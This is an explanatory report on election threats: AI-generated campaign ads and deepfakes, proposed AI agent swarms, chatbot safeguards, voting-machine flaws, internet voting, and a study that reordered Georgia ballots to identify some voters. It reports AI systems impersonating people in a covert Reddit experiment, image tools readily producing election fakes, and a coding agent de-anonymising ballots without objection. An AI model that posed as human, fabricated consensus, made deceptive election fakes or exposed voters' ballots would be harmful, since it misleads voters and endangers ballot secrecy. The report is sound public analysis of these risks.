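Talarico's race shows how much these ads can differ. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading posts aloud. PolitiFact notes that he had written the posts but the footage was fake, so voters learned something true about his views in a misleading form. Later, an ad from his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed a fake Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a monologue on God and gender that the real Talarico never gave.

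*As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in September that it was unclear whether such ads would bring voters to the polls. It is still unclear, and no published study has yet linked AI-made ads or the fake Talarico video to votes in any midterm race. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, published three weeks after the election, found that the results raised tensions within online political communities but did not spur disruptive activity.

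### Why an effect on votes is hard to measure

The best study of Russia's social media campaign in the 2016 US election took until 2023 to appear. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues had surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and matched their answers to the posts that appeared in their feeds. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and those users were mostly strong Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

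The Republican tilt shows why the effect of these campaigns is hard to measure. The people who saw the most Russian posts voted heavily for Donald Trump, but nearly all of them would have voted for him anyway, so a simple comparison with other voters would make the posts look far more effective than they were. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees the posts. In a real election, exposure depends on whom the operators target and whom those people choose to follow.

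Small effects are also very hard to detect. Suppose a campaign changes the vote of one in every 200 people it reaches. To compare exposed and unexposed voters, the number of people a survey would need in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is a candidate's share of the vote, d is the difference to detect, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.005, n is about 157,000. Following the same people over time, as Eady and colleagues did, reduces the number needed, but 1,500 is still far too few.

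In 2016, Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined total of about 78,000 votes, or 0.6% of the votes cast there. So although the study rules out Russian tweets having transformed American opinion, it can't rule out an effect large enough to matter in an election that close. It also didn't cover Facebook, or the emails that Russian intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked, which news organisations reported on for weeks.

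### Would a swarm be different?

In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency paid hundreds of people to run its false accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which Schroeder, Cha and colleagues published in *Science* in January 2026, warns that swarms of AI agents could take over that work. Each agent would have its own lasting identity and memory. The agents would pursue a common goal, vary what they wrote, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Platforms often catch older networks of fake accounts by spotting near-identical messages posted at the same time, a pattern a swarm could avoid.

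The article contains a warning and proposals, but no measurements of a swarm at work. There is some evidence, however, that the accounts could pass as human. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum, some written as invented people such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. Many people thought it was unethical, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

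Some researchers doubt that more propaganda means more persuasion. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that people who want misinformation can already find plenty, so a larger supply has little effect as long as demand and attention stay the same. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes a similar case.

The figures from 2016 help show where the two sides differ. Russian accounts supplied about 4 of the 145 posts a day that the average participant saw from the three kinds of source, or under 3%. If participants had seen ten times as many Russian posts, the share would have been 40 of 181, or 22%, which would be hard to dismiss. But posting ten times as much doesn't make people see ten times as much, because platforms rank posts largely by how users respond. A swarm would need real people to engage with it, or enough fake engagement to raise its posts in the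 ranking.

Schroeder and colleagues are especially worried about false consensus, which doesn't require persuading anyone with an argument. A swarm could make a fringe view look common or a popular one look rare, and in Kuran's model that can be enough to change whether people speak out.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments on a news site a single fake positive vote, which raised the comments' final ratings by 25% on average. Comments about politics were among those affected. Fake negative votes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. The experiment shows that people follow an apparent crowd on small matters, but voting on a comment takes much less commitment than speaking out against a government, so it doesn't establish whether they would do the same on large ones.

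A swarm also becomes less useful once people know about it. If citizens assume that online crowds are fake, an invented majority won't impress them, but neither will a real crowd of dissidents online. That would help a government that wants its critics to feel alone.

### Bans and refusals

An AI company can read what operators type into its chatbot, so it can see parts of a campaign that no other outsider can. The Russians who wrote up their work in ChatGPT gave OpenAI access to their internal reports, and Linvill thinks this helped get them caught.

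However, bans are often temporary. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier and then found trying to use its models again. The operators had also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. As with extortion, companies cannot monitor the use of downloaded models.

Models can refuse some requests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed online as Chinese immigrants in the United States and asked ChatGPT for comments insulting the dissident Li Ying. The models refused to write personal attacks on him.

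The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six chatbots' refusals more systematically between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six declined to endorse false claims about rigged machines or mass voter fraud, even when pressed, though they made some factual errors. Claude, for example, rightly rejected the idea that bribing a single election worker could rig an election, but wrongly stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

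The safeguards on images, audio and video were much weaker. Every tool the center tested produced convincing fakes, including a raid on a voter registration drive and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Some tools left the incriminating detail out of a deceptive scene, but it was easy to add. The researchers then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, and most got it wrong, even about images they had made.

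In October the center repeated some tests. OpenAI had improved, and ChatGPT now answered the election fraud prompts with cartoons. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order, with some garbled text, that it had refused to make in April. Companies had already trained their chatbots to reject false claims in text, so the gap in images looks more like a choice about priorities than a technical limit, though recognising fakes is harder to fix.

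### Labels and laws

No US federal rule requires political ads to disclose the use of AI, and state rules vary. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame this patchwork for the many AI ads that disclose nothing. In the Wesleyan Media Project's September count, 69% of the AI ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, had no disclaimer. Ridout also told Rogelberg that false claims may influence voters even when they recognise that an ad is AI-made.

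To make fakes traceable, California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to attach data about an image's origin and to offer free public tools for detecting synthetic media. After the law took effect, the Brennan Center found that chatbots still failed to spot AI-made images. Many people will ask a chatbot whether an image is real without knowing that a separate detection tool exists.

More than half of US states have laws on political deepfakes, but American courts give political speech strong protection. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian laws, one restricting deceptive election content and the other requiring large platforms to remove or label it. States also can't easily punish people abroad. A 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to influence the result. The fake Talarico video appeared two weeks before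 election day, but if Storm-1516 made it, the people responsible are probably in Russia.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator who wanted to apply it to an election campaign would struggle, as researchers do, to show what voters would otherwise have done.

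Separate EU rules on political advertising have applied since October 2025. Ads must carry a label naming who paid for them, and sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. That leaves fewer paid ads for foreign governments to hide among, but it also makes it harder for honest, little-known candidates to reach voters. Covert campaigns can ignore the rules. TikTok already banned paid political content in 2024, and Georgescu's promoters used it there anyway.

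### Who warns the public?

When laws and filters fail to stop a false story, someone can still quickly tell voters it is false, but the US federal government has withdrawn from much of this work. After Russia's interference in 2016, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency trained local election officials, gave them free services and helped them share information about threats. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said that much of this support had gone within a year and a half. Officials and others interviewed for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also described weaker cooperation with states and industry.

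In July 2026, President Trump warned in a primetime address that foreign powers could attack US election infrastructure, and alleged that China had sought to influence the 2020 election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes that he gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election, and that his administration had scaled back efforts to limit foreign disinformation.

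States run American elections, and several state administrators told a conference last summer that they had filled the gaps in time for the midterms. Restoring the federal money might not bring back the old arrangement. According to Norden, many election officials would now refuse it because they no longer trust the federal government, and the people they used to work with have left. Private companies and independent researchers traced the Talarico video. They can publish their findings, but they can't see classified intelligence or order a platform to hand over its records.

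## Can electronic voting systems be made to report a false result?

Someone who could falsify the count wouldn't need to influence voters. Security researchers have repeatedly found flaws in voting equipment that would let an attacker alter votes, but there is no public evidence that anyone has hacked voting machines to change who won an American election.

### A flaw, an attack and a changed outcome

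Arguments about hacked elections often fail to separate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a voting machine has a flaw, that someone exploited the flaw, and that this changed who won.

Researchers can show that a flaw exists by testing the equipment, ideally with another team confirming the result. Investigators can show that someone exploited it only if they find traces on machines used in an election, such as altered software, or a gap between the paper ballots and the electronic total that honest mistakes can't explain. They also need to know how many votes were affected to show that the attack changed the outcome. Each vote switched from the leader to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so reversing a result takes switching just over half the margin. Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes in 2020, so reversing that result would have taken 5,890 switched votes, while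 switching 500 would have been a serious crime without changing the winner.

Finding "no evidence" of an attack is more reassuring the harder someone has looked for it. A researcher who tests a spare machine in a laboratory won't find traces of a past attack, because nobody voted on that machine. A skilled attacker might also erase the traces.

### Georgia's touchscreens

A lawsuit over Georgia's voting equipment led to one of the most thorough public reviews of an American voting machine. In September 2020 the court gave the plaintiffs access to one of the state's ballot-marking devices, which Dominion Voting Systems had supplied. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, tested it with Drew Springall of Auburn University. In about 12 person-weeks they found flaws in nearly every part of the system that an attacker might reach. The worst would let someone who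 had broken into a county's central election computer spread malicious software to every ballot-marking device in the county without physical access to the devices.

Georgia's scanners count only the barcode on the printout, not the text beside it. If an attacker changed just the barcode, a hand count of the text could reveal it. If the text changed too, only the voter could notice, and most voters don't look closely. When Halderman and his students ran a mock election on secretly rigged devices, only about 6% of the voters reported the errors. He estimates that rigged devices could reverse a result with a 0.5% margin and cause less than one complaint per polling place on average. But an attacker would have to guess the margin in advance, and altering extra ballots to be safe would produce more complaints.

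The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed the flaws in June 2022. Brumback (2022), in *Voting software in some states is vulnerable to hacking*, reported that the agency's advisory listed nine flaws and that at least 16 states used the equipment, mostly for voters who couldn't mark paper by hand. CISA had no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to alter results. Its executive director said that states' normal procedures would detect such an attack, but the advisory urged states to take further precautions promptly. Halderman agreed that there was no evidence of an attack in 2020, but he hadn't been looking for one.

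Dominion hired MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to respond. MITRE called the attacks "operationally infeasible", but it wrongly assumed that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. Early in 2021, election insiders in a Georgia county had repeatedly let outsiders use its equipment, and copies of the state's voting software had spread widely. The software would help someone prepare an attack, but to change a statewide result they would still need to get into the central computer of at least one large county. MITRE was probably right that this is hard, but it overstated the difficulty by calling the attacks infeasible.

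Fixing the flaws took years. Halderman submitted his report in July 2021, and federal officials certified Dominion's updated software in March 2023. Georgia then announced it would not install the update until after the November 2024 presidential election. A state official called Halderman's claims "exaggerated". The federal body that certifies voting machines said none of the flaws violated its requirements, so certification evidently doesn't show that a machine can resist a determined attacker.

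### Puerto Rico's machines

In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, took voting machines and data from Puerto Rico. According to a Reuters article in the Jerusalem Post, sources said the aim was to investigate claims that Venezuela had hacked the machines, and the investigation found no clear evidence that it had. ODNI denied any link to Venezuela and said it was looking for security weaknesses.

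Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* reports that the contractor, Mojave Research, identified at least 12 serious flaws in commercial software on the Dominion system in about six weeks, and demonstrated that five of them could be exploited. None of the flaws was new, and fixes already existed, in some cases since well before the 2024 election. The researchers also found reused passwords, disabled firewalls and active cellular modems on a system that was supposed to be isolated.

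Unlike Halderman, Mojave had data from equipment that people had voted on. It found no sign that anyone had used the flaws or altered votes, which is stronger evidence than a laboratory test could provide. The finding isn't conclusive, because Mojave considered its report preliminary and wanted another six months to a year to examine the data. Mojave also studied only one supplier's system in one place. Its chief technology officer, Manbir Gulati, suspects that other suppliers' machines have similar problems.

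Mojave expected to grow its team from about 10 people to 60 and examine more systems before the 2026 midterms, but the government stopped the work in October 2025. Its chief executive, Jason Wareham, believes this was partly because Mojave hadn't found proof that the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump. He said an ODNI official told him that Kurt Olsen, a Trump adviser who had disputed the 2020 result, had led the effort to end the work. Wareham acknowledged he had no direct proof that the White House ordered it to end. ODNI has said the contract ended because Mojave had finished its analysis.

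The repairs Mojave recommended don't seem to have been made. Mojave had proposed an emergency plan to make states update their software, but sources told Reuters that the plan still hadn't gone into effect in June 2026 (Banco, Stewart and Landay, 2026, *Exclusive-White House delays release of US voting machine study as midterms near*). In August, Gulati expected the machines to be in much the same condition that November. Liberty Vote, which had bought Dominion's election business, said it had never received Mojave's report.

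### Intelligence reports held back and released

Banco and colleagues also revealed that White House officials had for months held back a separate ODNI report on weaknesses in voting machines. Their sources said the report described outdated software and machines that could connect to the internet, and recommended updates. It did not conclude that anyone had used the weaknesses to change votes. Some White House officials feared that publishing it would make voters, especially Republicans, lose confidence in elections. Others thought it gave too little support to Trump's false claim that he had won in 2020.

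The delay made it harder to fix the machines in time. ODNI officials and outside experts had urged the White House in late 2025 to start, because coordinating updates with the states takes months. US law requires the intelligence agencies to report on election vulnerabilities at least 180 days before a federal election. In July, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the agencies were breaking this law. CISA released an election security plan only 40 days before the vote, which election officials said was too late, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026).

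Trump released older intelligence documents with his televised address that July. The White House's *Election Integrity* page presents them as proof that voting machines are extremely exposed to attack, and quotes a judgement that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea can compromise US election infrastructure. But it also quotes analysts who thought the most vulnerable parts were voter registration databases, electronic lists of voters at polling places, and official websites. An attacker who got into those could cause long queues or stop some people from voting, but could not change votes already cast.

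The analysts were more confident about the count itself. ABC News' *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026) quotes their 2020 judgement that an adversary could alter results in some places but would find it difficult to do so widely enough to change a national outcome. They also thought that paper records and audits would very likely expose an attempt. The documents revealed more about China's collection of data on American voters, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that those reviewed so far contain no new joint assessment by the agencies showing that China went on to attack the voting process.

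### What AI changes

AI can now find and exploit software flaws much faster than most people can. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability. The Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) argued that the danger to elections differed from earlier ones "only in degree — not in kind". A human expert could have found even the previously unknown flaws that Mythos found. Nearly every US vote now has a paper record, up from three quarters in 2016, and officials prepare backups in case equipment fails.

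Events later in the year mostly support the first part of this argument. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

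Even a difference in degree can matter a great deal if attackers speed up and election offices don't, and some offices have poor security practice. In Puerto Rico, nobody had installed the fixes for old flaws, so an attacker wouldn't have needed AI to discover a new one. AI could still help an attacker with little expertise use a known flaw. It can also help suppliers find and repair flaws, but in Georgia the slow part came after the repair, while the update waited for certification and then for the state to install it. In a Brennan Center survey, 75% of local election officials said their state or local government had provided nothing extra to make up for federal cuts.

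Other obstacles don't depend on software skill. Many voting machines are offline for most or all of their use, so an attacker needs physical access to them or to compromise a computer that connects to them. American elections also involve thousands of local jurisdictions with different rules and equipment. This variety offers less protection than it used to because AI agents could study many systems at once. A close presidential race may also depend on only a few large counties. But an AI system can't change the marks on a paper ballot in a locked box, so its main advantage would be in places where nobody checks the paper ballots properly.

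### Outsiders, insiders, suppliers and governments

Outside hackers have the most difficulty reaching the count, so they tend to attack whatever is online. In May 2014 hackers broke into Ukraine's election commission and prepared a false result for its website that showed a far-right candidate winning the presidency. Officials removed it shortly before it would have appeared, but Russian state television reported it anyway. Ukraine's paper ballots were unaffected. AI probably helps outsiders most, because they usually lack skill.

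Insiders already have access to voting machines. Besides the officials in Georgia, another example is Tina Peters, the clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, who was involved in a breach of the county's machines. Data from them later appeared online, and in 2024 a jury convicted her of crimes connected with the breach. There is no evidence that the Georgia or Colorado breach changed votes. An insider can usually affect only one county, but could give a remote attacker the access that AI can't supply.

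A supplier provides software to counties in several states, so tampering with that software might affect many places at once. Neither Halderman nor Mojave accused Dominion of planting flaws deliberately, and poor engineering explains what they found. But a hacker who broke into a supplier's systems could try to alter an update before customers received it. Testing might not catch this, which would leave paper ballots as the main protection.

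A government that runs its own elections can announce a false result without hacking the voting machines. In 2017 Smartmatic, the company that supplied Venezuela's voting machines, said the authorities had overstated turnout in a national vote by at least a million votes. In 2024 the country's electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner with 51% and never published the results from individual machines. Opposition volunteers had collected printed tallies from more than 80% of the machines, and these showed their candidate, Edmundo González, with about two thirds of the vote. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observed the election, later backed those figures.

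Venezuela's voting machines seem to have counted correctly, but the electoral council announced a different result. This is the clearest recent case of a false result in a country that votes electronically, and AI had no part in it. Maduro stayed in office after the false result was exposed, until American forces seized him in January 2026. For its result to stand, the council needed control of the institutions that could have overruled it, which a software flaw can't provide.

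The US Constitution leaves running elections to the states, not the federal government. But before the 2026 midterms, the Trump administration threatened to seize voting machines and prosecute election officials, according to Fifield and Elkind (2026) in *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*. A government that seized the machines and ballots after a vote could interfere with the evidence even if it hadn't altered the count.

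### Voting over the internet

Internet voting lacks two of the protections that other elections have, because attackers can reach the system from anywhere and there is usually no paper ballot that the voter has marked or checked. The Brennan Center's reassurance about AI therefore doesn't apply to internet voting.

Twenty-one computer scientists jointly warned in January 2026 that internet voting is too insecure for public elections and that existing technology can't fix this. Malicious software could change a vote before it left the voter's phone, and anyone who controlled the server might change many votes without detection. Some systems let voters check what the server received, but the scientists said that few voters would check and that those who found an error couldn't prove it to officials.

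More than half of voters in Estonia's 2023 parliamentary election cast their ballots online. Online voters identify themselves with a state-issued digital ID and can use a second device to check their vote. Defenders of the system point out that nobody has shown that an attacker altered an Estonian election, and that online voting makes it easier for people abroad or with disabilities to vote.

In 2014 a team that included Halderman and Springall reported careless procedures in Estonia's election office, demonstrated attacks on a copy of the online voting system, and recommended that Estonia stop using the system. Estonian officials answered that the attacks weren't practical and that they had safeguards against them. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian ID cards. The flaw was a foreign supplier's mistake, and it weakened the ID system that online voting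 relied on. The government went ahead with online voting in that October's local elections, and suspended the affected cards' digital certificates in November.

In Estonia's 2023 election, the far-right party EKRE led as the paper votes were reported, then fell behind when the online votes came in. It alleged fraud, and the Supreme Court rejected its complaints. Online and paper voters often support different parties, so the change wasn't suspicious in itself. But EKRE's supporters couldn't settle their doubts by watching someone count the online ballots by hand.

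Switzerland has been more cautious. In 2019 Swiss Post invited outsiders to examine its internet voting system, and researchers found that someone who controlled part of the system could alter votes and still produce an apparently valid proof of a correct count. The Swiss stopped using it and resumed trials in 2023 with a redesigned version. Voters receive paper codes by post and compare them with the codes on their screen to check that their device sent the right vote. Federal rules limit online voting to 30% of the electorate in any canton and 10% nationwide.

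Those limits are probably the best defence of the Swiss trials, because even a completely false online count could change only a fairly close result. Estonia has no such limit. Small trials can still go wrong. In March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 online votes and had no paper versions to count instead, though the votes were too few to change any result.

### The midterms of November 2026

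Paper ballots limited the harm from a much larger failure in Westchester County, New York. Scanners rejected ballots on election day in all but one of the county's municipalities, according to *Programming update led to Westchester election machine problems; county executive ‘furious’* (Katz, 2026). The county executive said the problem affected up to 250,000 ballots. *Kathy Hochul blames 'glitch' for polling machines issue in Westchester, NY* (Silverman, 2026) reported that voters continued to fill in their ballots, which poll workers stored in emergency bags for later counting.

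Officials blamed faulty programming, and no published evidence points to an attack. The county includes part of a closely fought congressional district, and both campaigns there sought a joint court order on how to count the ballots (Yi and Campbell's *Voting machine snafu may delay results in NY House race* (2026)). The Republican incumbent, Mike Lawler, then conceded before the count had finished (CBS News' *Rep. Mike Lawler calls Cait Conley to concede N.Y.-17 race* (2026)). The northern Westchester part of the district leaned strongly Democratic, so he had little reason to expect the remaining ballots to win him the race.

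Elsewhere, voting mostly went smoothly, with sporadic and fairly typical problems (Huseman, 2026, *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly*). One state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to its ballot drop box locator (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*). That fits the intelligence analysts' view that websites are easier targets than the vote count.

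A smooth election day doesn't rule out a hidden attack on the machines, because a successful one would cause no visible disruption. Verified Voting, a group that campaigns for paper records, attributed a smooth election day to paper ballots and preparation, but noted that officials still had to reconcile their records and carry out audits.

Some equipment fails in every large election, so a broken scanner alone is weak evidence of hacking. Spotlight PA (2025), a news organisation in Pennsylvania, found that malfunctions had prevented 1,673 people from voting or delayed them across three of the state's elections, a number equal to 0.014% of the votes cast.

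### False claims of hacking

Mistakes can also produce a false result for a few hours. In 2020 Antrim County, a Republican area of Michigan, at first wrongly reported that Biden was ahead. Officials hadn't updated all the county's equipment after a late change to the ballot. They corrected the figures, and a hand count confirmed that Trump had won there. Activists still cited the county for months as proof that Dominion's machines were rigged.

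Supporters of both parties make such claims. When dozens of ballot-counting machines malfunctioned in Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2022, Trump and his supporters alleged foul play (Roll Call, 2022). In 2026, equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*).

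During early voting that October, most of the accusations came from Democratic voters. ABC News' *Why reported challenges with touchscreen voting machines don't signal election rigging* (2026) describes voters in several states who said touchscreens had selected Republicans when they chose Democrats. One was Stella Parton, Dolly Parton's sister, who said she had to correct her vote three times near Nashville. Local officials found no discrepancies in the equipment. Election officials generally blame such problems on stray touches or poorly calibrated screens, and voters can correct their choices before casting the ballot. This explanation is more plausible than fraud, because a competent attacker would avoid showing voters the wrong choice and alerting them to the problem.

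These claims can do practical damage. The people who copied Georgia's voting software were looking for proof that Trump had won in 2020, and by spreading the software they made a real attack easier to prepare. In Puerto Rico, the theory about Venezuela reportedly led the government to examine machines that did need repairs, but frustration over the lack of proof may have helped end the work. The claims also harm the machines' suppliers. In 2023 Fox News paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit over false claims about the 2020 election.

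Security researchers need to publicise flaws so that officials fix them, but people who want to discredit an election can present the same flaws as evidence of fraud. Researchers warned of this after Mojave presented its findings, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Voting Machines Have Real Security Issues* (2026). Keeping the flaws secret would leave the machines unrepaired and make officials look dishonest when the details came out.

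A ruler could also falsely claim hacking or foreign manipulation to dismiss a real defeat, and then to justify taking control of the next election.

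## Could someone find out how people voted and punish them for it?

An honest count can still help someone control voters if it reveals who cast which vote. Ballot secrecy, the guarantee that nobody can learn how a particular person voted, protects against both bribes and threats. Few people will pay for a vote they can't check, and an employer who threatens to sack workers for voting the wrong way needs to know how each of them voted to carry out the threat.

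Suppose an employer orders a worker to vote for a particular candidate. Roughly, the worker will obey if

q × L > c

Here L is how much the worker would lose if punished, and c is how much the worker minds voting for that candidate. The term q is how much more likely the worker thinks punishment is after disobeying than after obeying. If the employer can't learn anything about the vote, disobeying adds no risk, so q is zero and even a terrible punishment gives the worker no reason to obey.

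The employer doesn't need proof, though. Suppose there are two candidates, and the employer guesses each worker's vote correctly 80% of the time and sacks everyone who seems to have disobeyed. A worker who disobeys has an 80% chance of losing the job and one who obeys has a 20% chance, so q is 0.6 and the threat is still strong. Because q is the worker's own estimate, the threat is just as strong if the worker wrongly believes the employer can find out.

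### What the secret ballot changed

Voters in many countries used to announce their choice aloud or hand in a ballot printed by a party, often on paper that onlookers could recognise. In 1856 the Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia introduced ballots that voters marked in private. Britain did the same in 1872, and most US states followed between 1888 and the mid-1890s.

Some of the best evidence on the effects of ballot secrecy comes from Chile, where the parties printed their own ballot papers until 1958. A landowner could hand one to each resident farm worker and make sure it went into the box. Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, found that areas with more of these workers had voted much more heavily for the right-wing parties that landowners favoured. The difference disappeared once the government began printing a single official ballot. Chile also lifted its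 ban on the Communist Party that year, which may explain part of the change.

In the United States, Heckelman (1995) estimated that secret ballot laws lowered turnout in elections for state governor by about seven percentage points, presumably because parties stopped paying people to vote. The new ballots also required voters to read, so some of the drop was probably due to people who couldn't. Cox and Kousser (1981) studied newspaper reports from rural New York and found that once parties could no longer check how people voted, they more often paid their opponents' supporters to stay at home. A secret ballot doesn't hide whether a person voted, which is a public record in almost every US state.

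### Georgia's May primary

*An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (Springer, 2026) showed that ballots in Georgia are less secret than voters suppose. Scanners shuffle the anonymous cast-vote records to hide the order in which people voted, but a flaw in some Dominion scanners makes it possible to undo the shuffle. Max Springer, a Princeton AI researcher who says he is not a security researcher, used public records from the state's May 2026 primary, including the cast-vote records.

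Springer gave the published research on the flaw to an AI coding agent that cost him $20. Within a few hours, he had the order in which 1.52 million ballots were cast, 98.9% of the in-person ballots in 114 counties. The agent never refused or raised concerns.

An ordered list of ballots doesn't include voters' names. Using two public files, Springer could match about 1% of the early in-person voters he analysed to their ballots, because only one voter could have cast each of those ballots. With further public logs, the agent matched most of the 650 early in-person voters in Heard County, one of Georgia's smallest, to a particular ballot. He reports a similar result for 1,860 early voters at a busy polling place in Cherokee County. The study put 1.5 million ballots in order but matched only a few thousand people at most to specific ones, although Springer says he could repeat the matching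 in any affected county.

The share of voters who stand out is probably smaller in a general election than in a Georgia primary, where public records show which party's ballot each voter took and so narrow down whose ballot is whose.

Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) describe in *DVSorder* how they found the flaw in scanners used in parts of 21 US states and Canada. They disclosed it in October 2022, and federal officials certified a fix in March 2023 as part of the update that Georgia put off until after the 2024 election. Georgia still hadn't installed the update by the 2026 primary. Officials had estimated the cost at $15 million, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and neither the legislature nor the secretary of state's office had found the money.

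One reader of Springer's article suggested that Dominion had deliberately kept the order recoverable. The computer scientist David Jefferson replied that there was no evidence for this and that a programmer's ignorance was a much more likely explanation. Other systems have had similar problems. *Security analysis of the Australian Capital Territory's eVACS 2020/2024* (2024) reports recovering the voting order for almost all the electronic votes cast there in 2020, two years after someone first warned about the risk.

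Jeanne Dufort, who chairs a county Democratic committee in Georgia, says she used AI to match voters to ballots in one rural county within hours, although she has no technical training. There is no evidence that anyone has used the flaw to harm voters.

### Can anyone trust the matches?

Ray Lutz, who runs the election-monitoring group Citizens' Oversight, objected in a comment below Springer's article that people don't scan their ballots in the order they check in, because some take longer to vote. If one voter checks in and leaves without scanning a ballot, every later match could be off by one. Springer also can't confirm a match unless the voter reveals their vote. Gabriel Sterling of the Georgia secretary of state's office told the Atlanta newspaper that pairing voters with ballots still involved a fair amount of guessing.

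These objections are good reasons to doubt that Springer can determine every voter's ballot at a polling place. They matter less for the 1% whom he identified without relying on the check-in order. Voters also aren't safe from threats, because an employer who is right 80% of the time can still frighten people. Errors would mostly add victims, since some voters would be punished for votes they never cast and would have no safe way to prove the mistake.

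Sterling also argued that anyone who wanted to buy or coerce votes would find it easier to use mail ballots (Brumback, 2026, *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*). That is probably true for one vote at a time, because the buyer can watch the voter fill in the ballot. But matching records doesn't require the voter's cooperation or knowledge, and it can cover thousands of people after the election.

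Revealing how someone voted is a felony in Georgia, which should deter people from publishing a list. Someone who used the information quietly would be much harder to catch. The Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026) warns that an employer, a sheriff or an official who decides who receives benefits could act on a person's vote without explaining why. The group is suing over the records, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but a voter who was refused a permit would struggle to show that their vote was the reason.

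### Punishment without a secret ballot

Venezuela shows what can happen when a government's supporters have a list of its opponents. In 2003 and 2004, millions of people signed petitions for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez. Petition signatures aren't secret, and his supporters turned the names into a searchable database called Maisanta. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) compared signers with other voters in household survey data and found that after the list came out, signers' earnings fell by about 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Punishing signers took a list of names and willing officials and employers, but no AI.

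The next year, fear of such a list affected an election. A demonstration for observers showed that Venezuela's voting machines kept data that could reveal the order of votes, and polling stations were using fingerprint scanners to identify voters. The electoral council agreed to withdraw the scanners, but the main opposition parties still pulled out of the December 2005 legislative election days before the vote, saying they didn't trust the council. Only about a quarter of voters took part, and Chávez's allies won every seat. No public evidence shows that the government had matched anyone to a vote.

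### People who think their vote isn't secret

*Is There a Secret Ballot?* (2012) reports a nationally representative US survey in which 25% of respondents said they didn't believe their ballot choices were kept secret. Social pressures also seemed to affect these people's votes more, but this is a correlation, and people who doubt the secrecy of the ballot may differ from others in many ways.

Experiments give stronger evidence on how beliefs about ballot secrecy affect whether people vote at all. Before the 2010 US general election, researchers mailed information about ballot secrecy to randomly chosen registered voters. *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* reports that the letters raised turnout by more than three percentage points, or about a fifth, among people with no record of having voted. They had no apparent effect on people who had voted before. A standard letter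 urging people to vote has a notably smaller effect on people with no voting record, so the assurance about secrecy seems to have mattered in itself. *Nongovernmental Campaign Communication Providing Ballot Secrecy Assurances Increases Turnout* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) reports two further large experiments in which such messages raised turnout even though they didn't come from the government.

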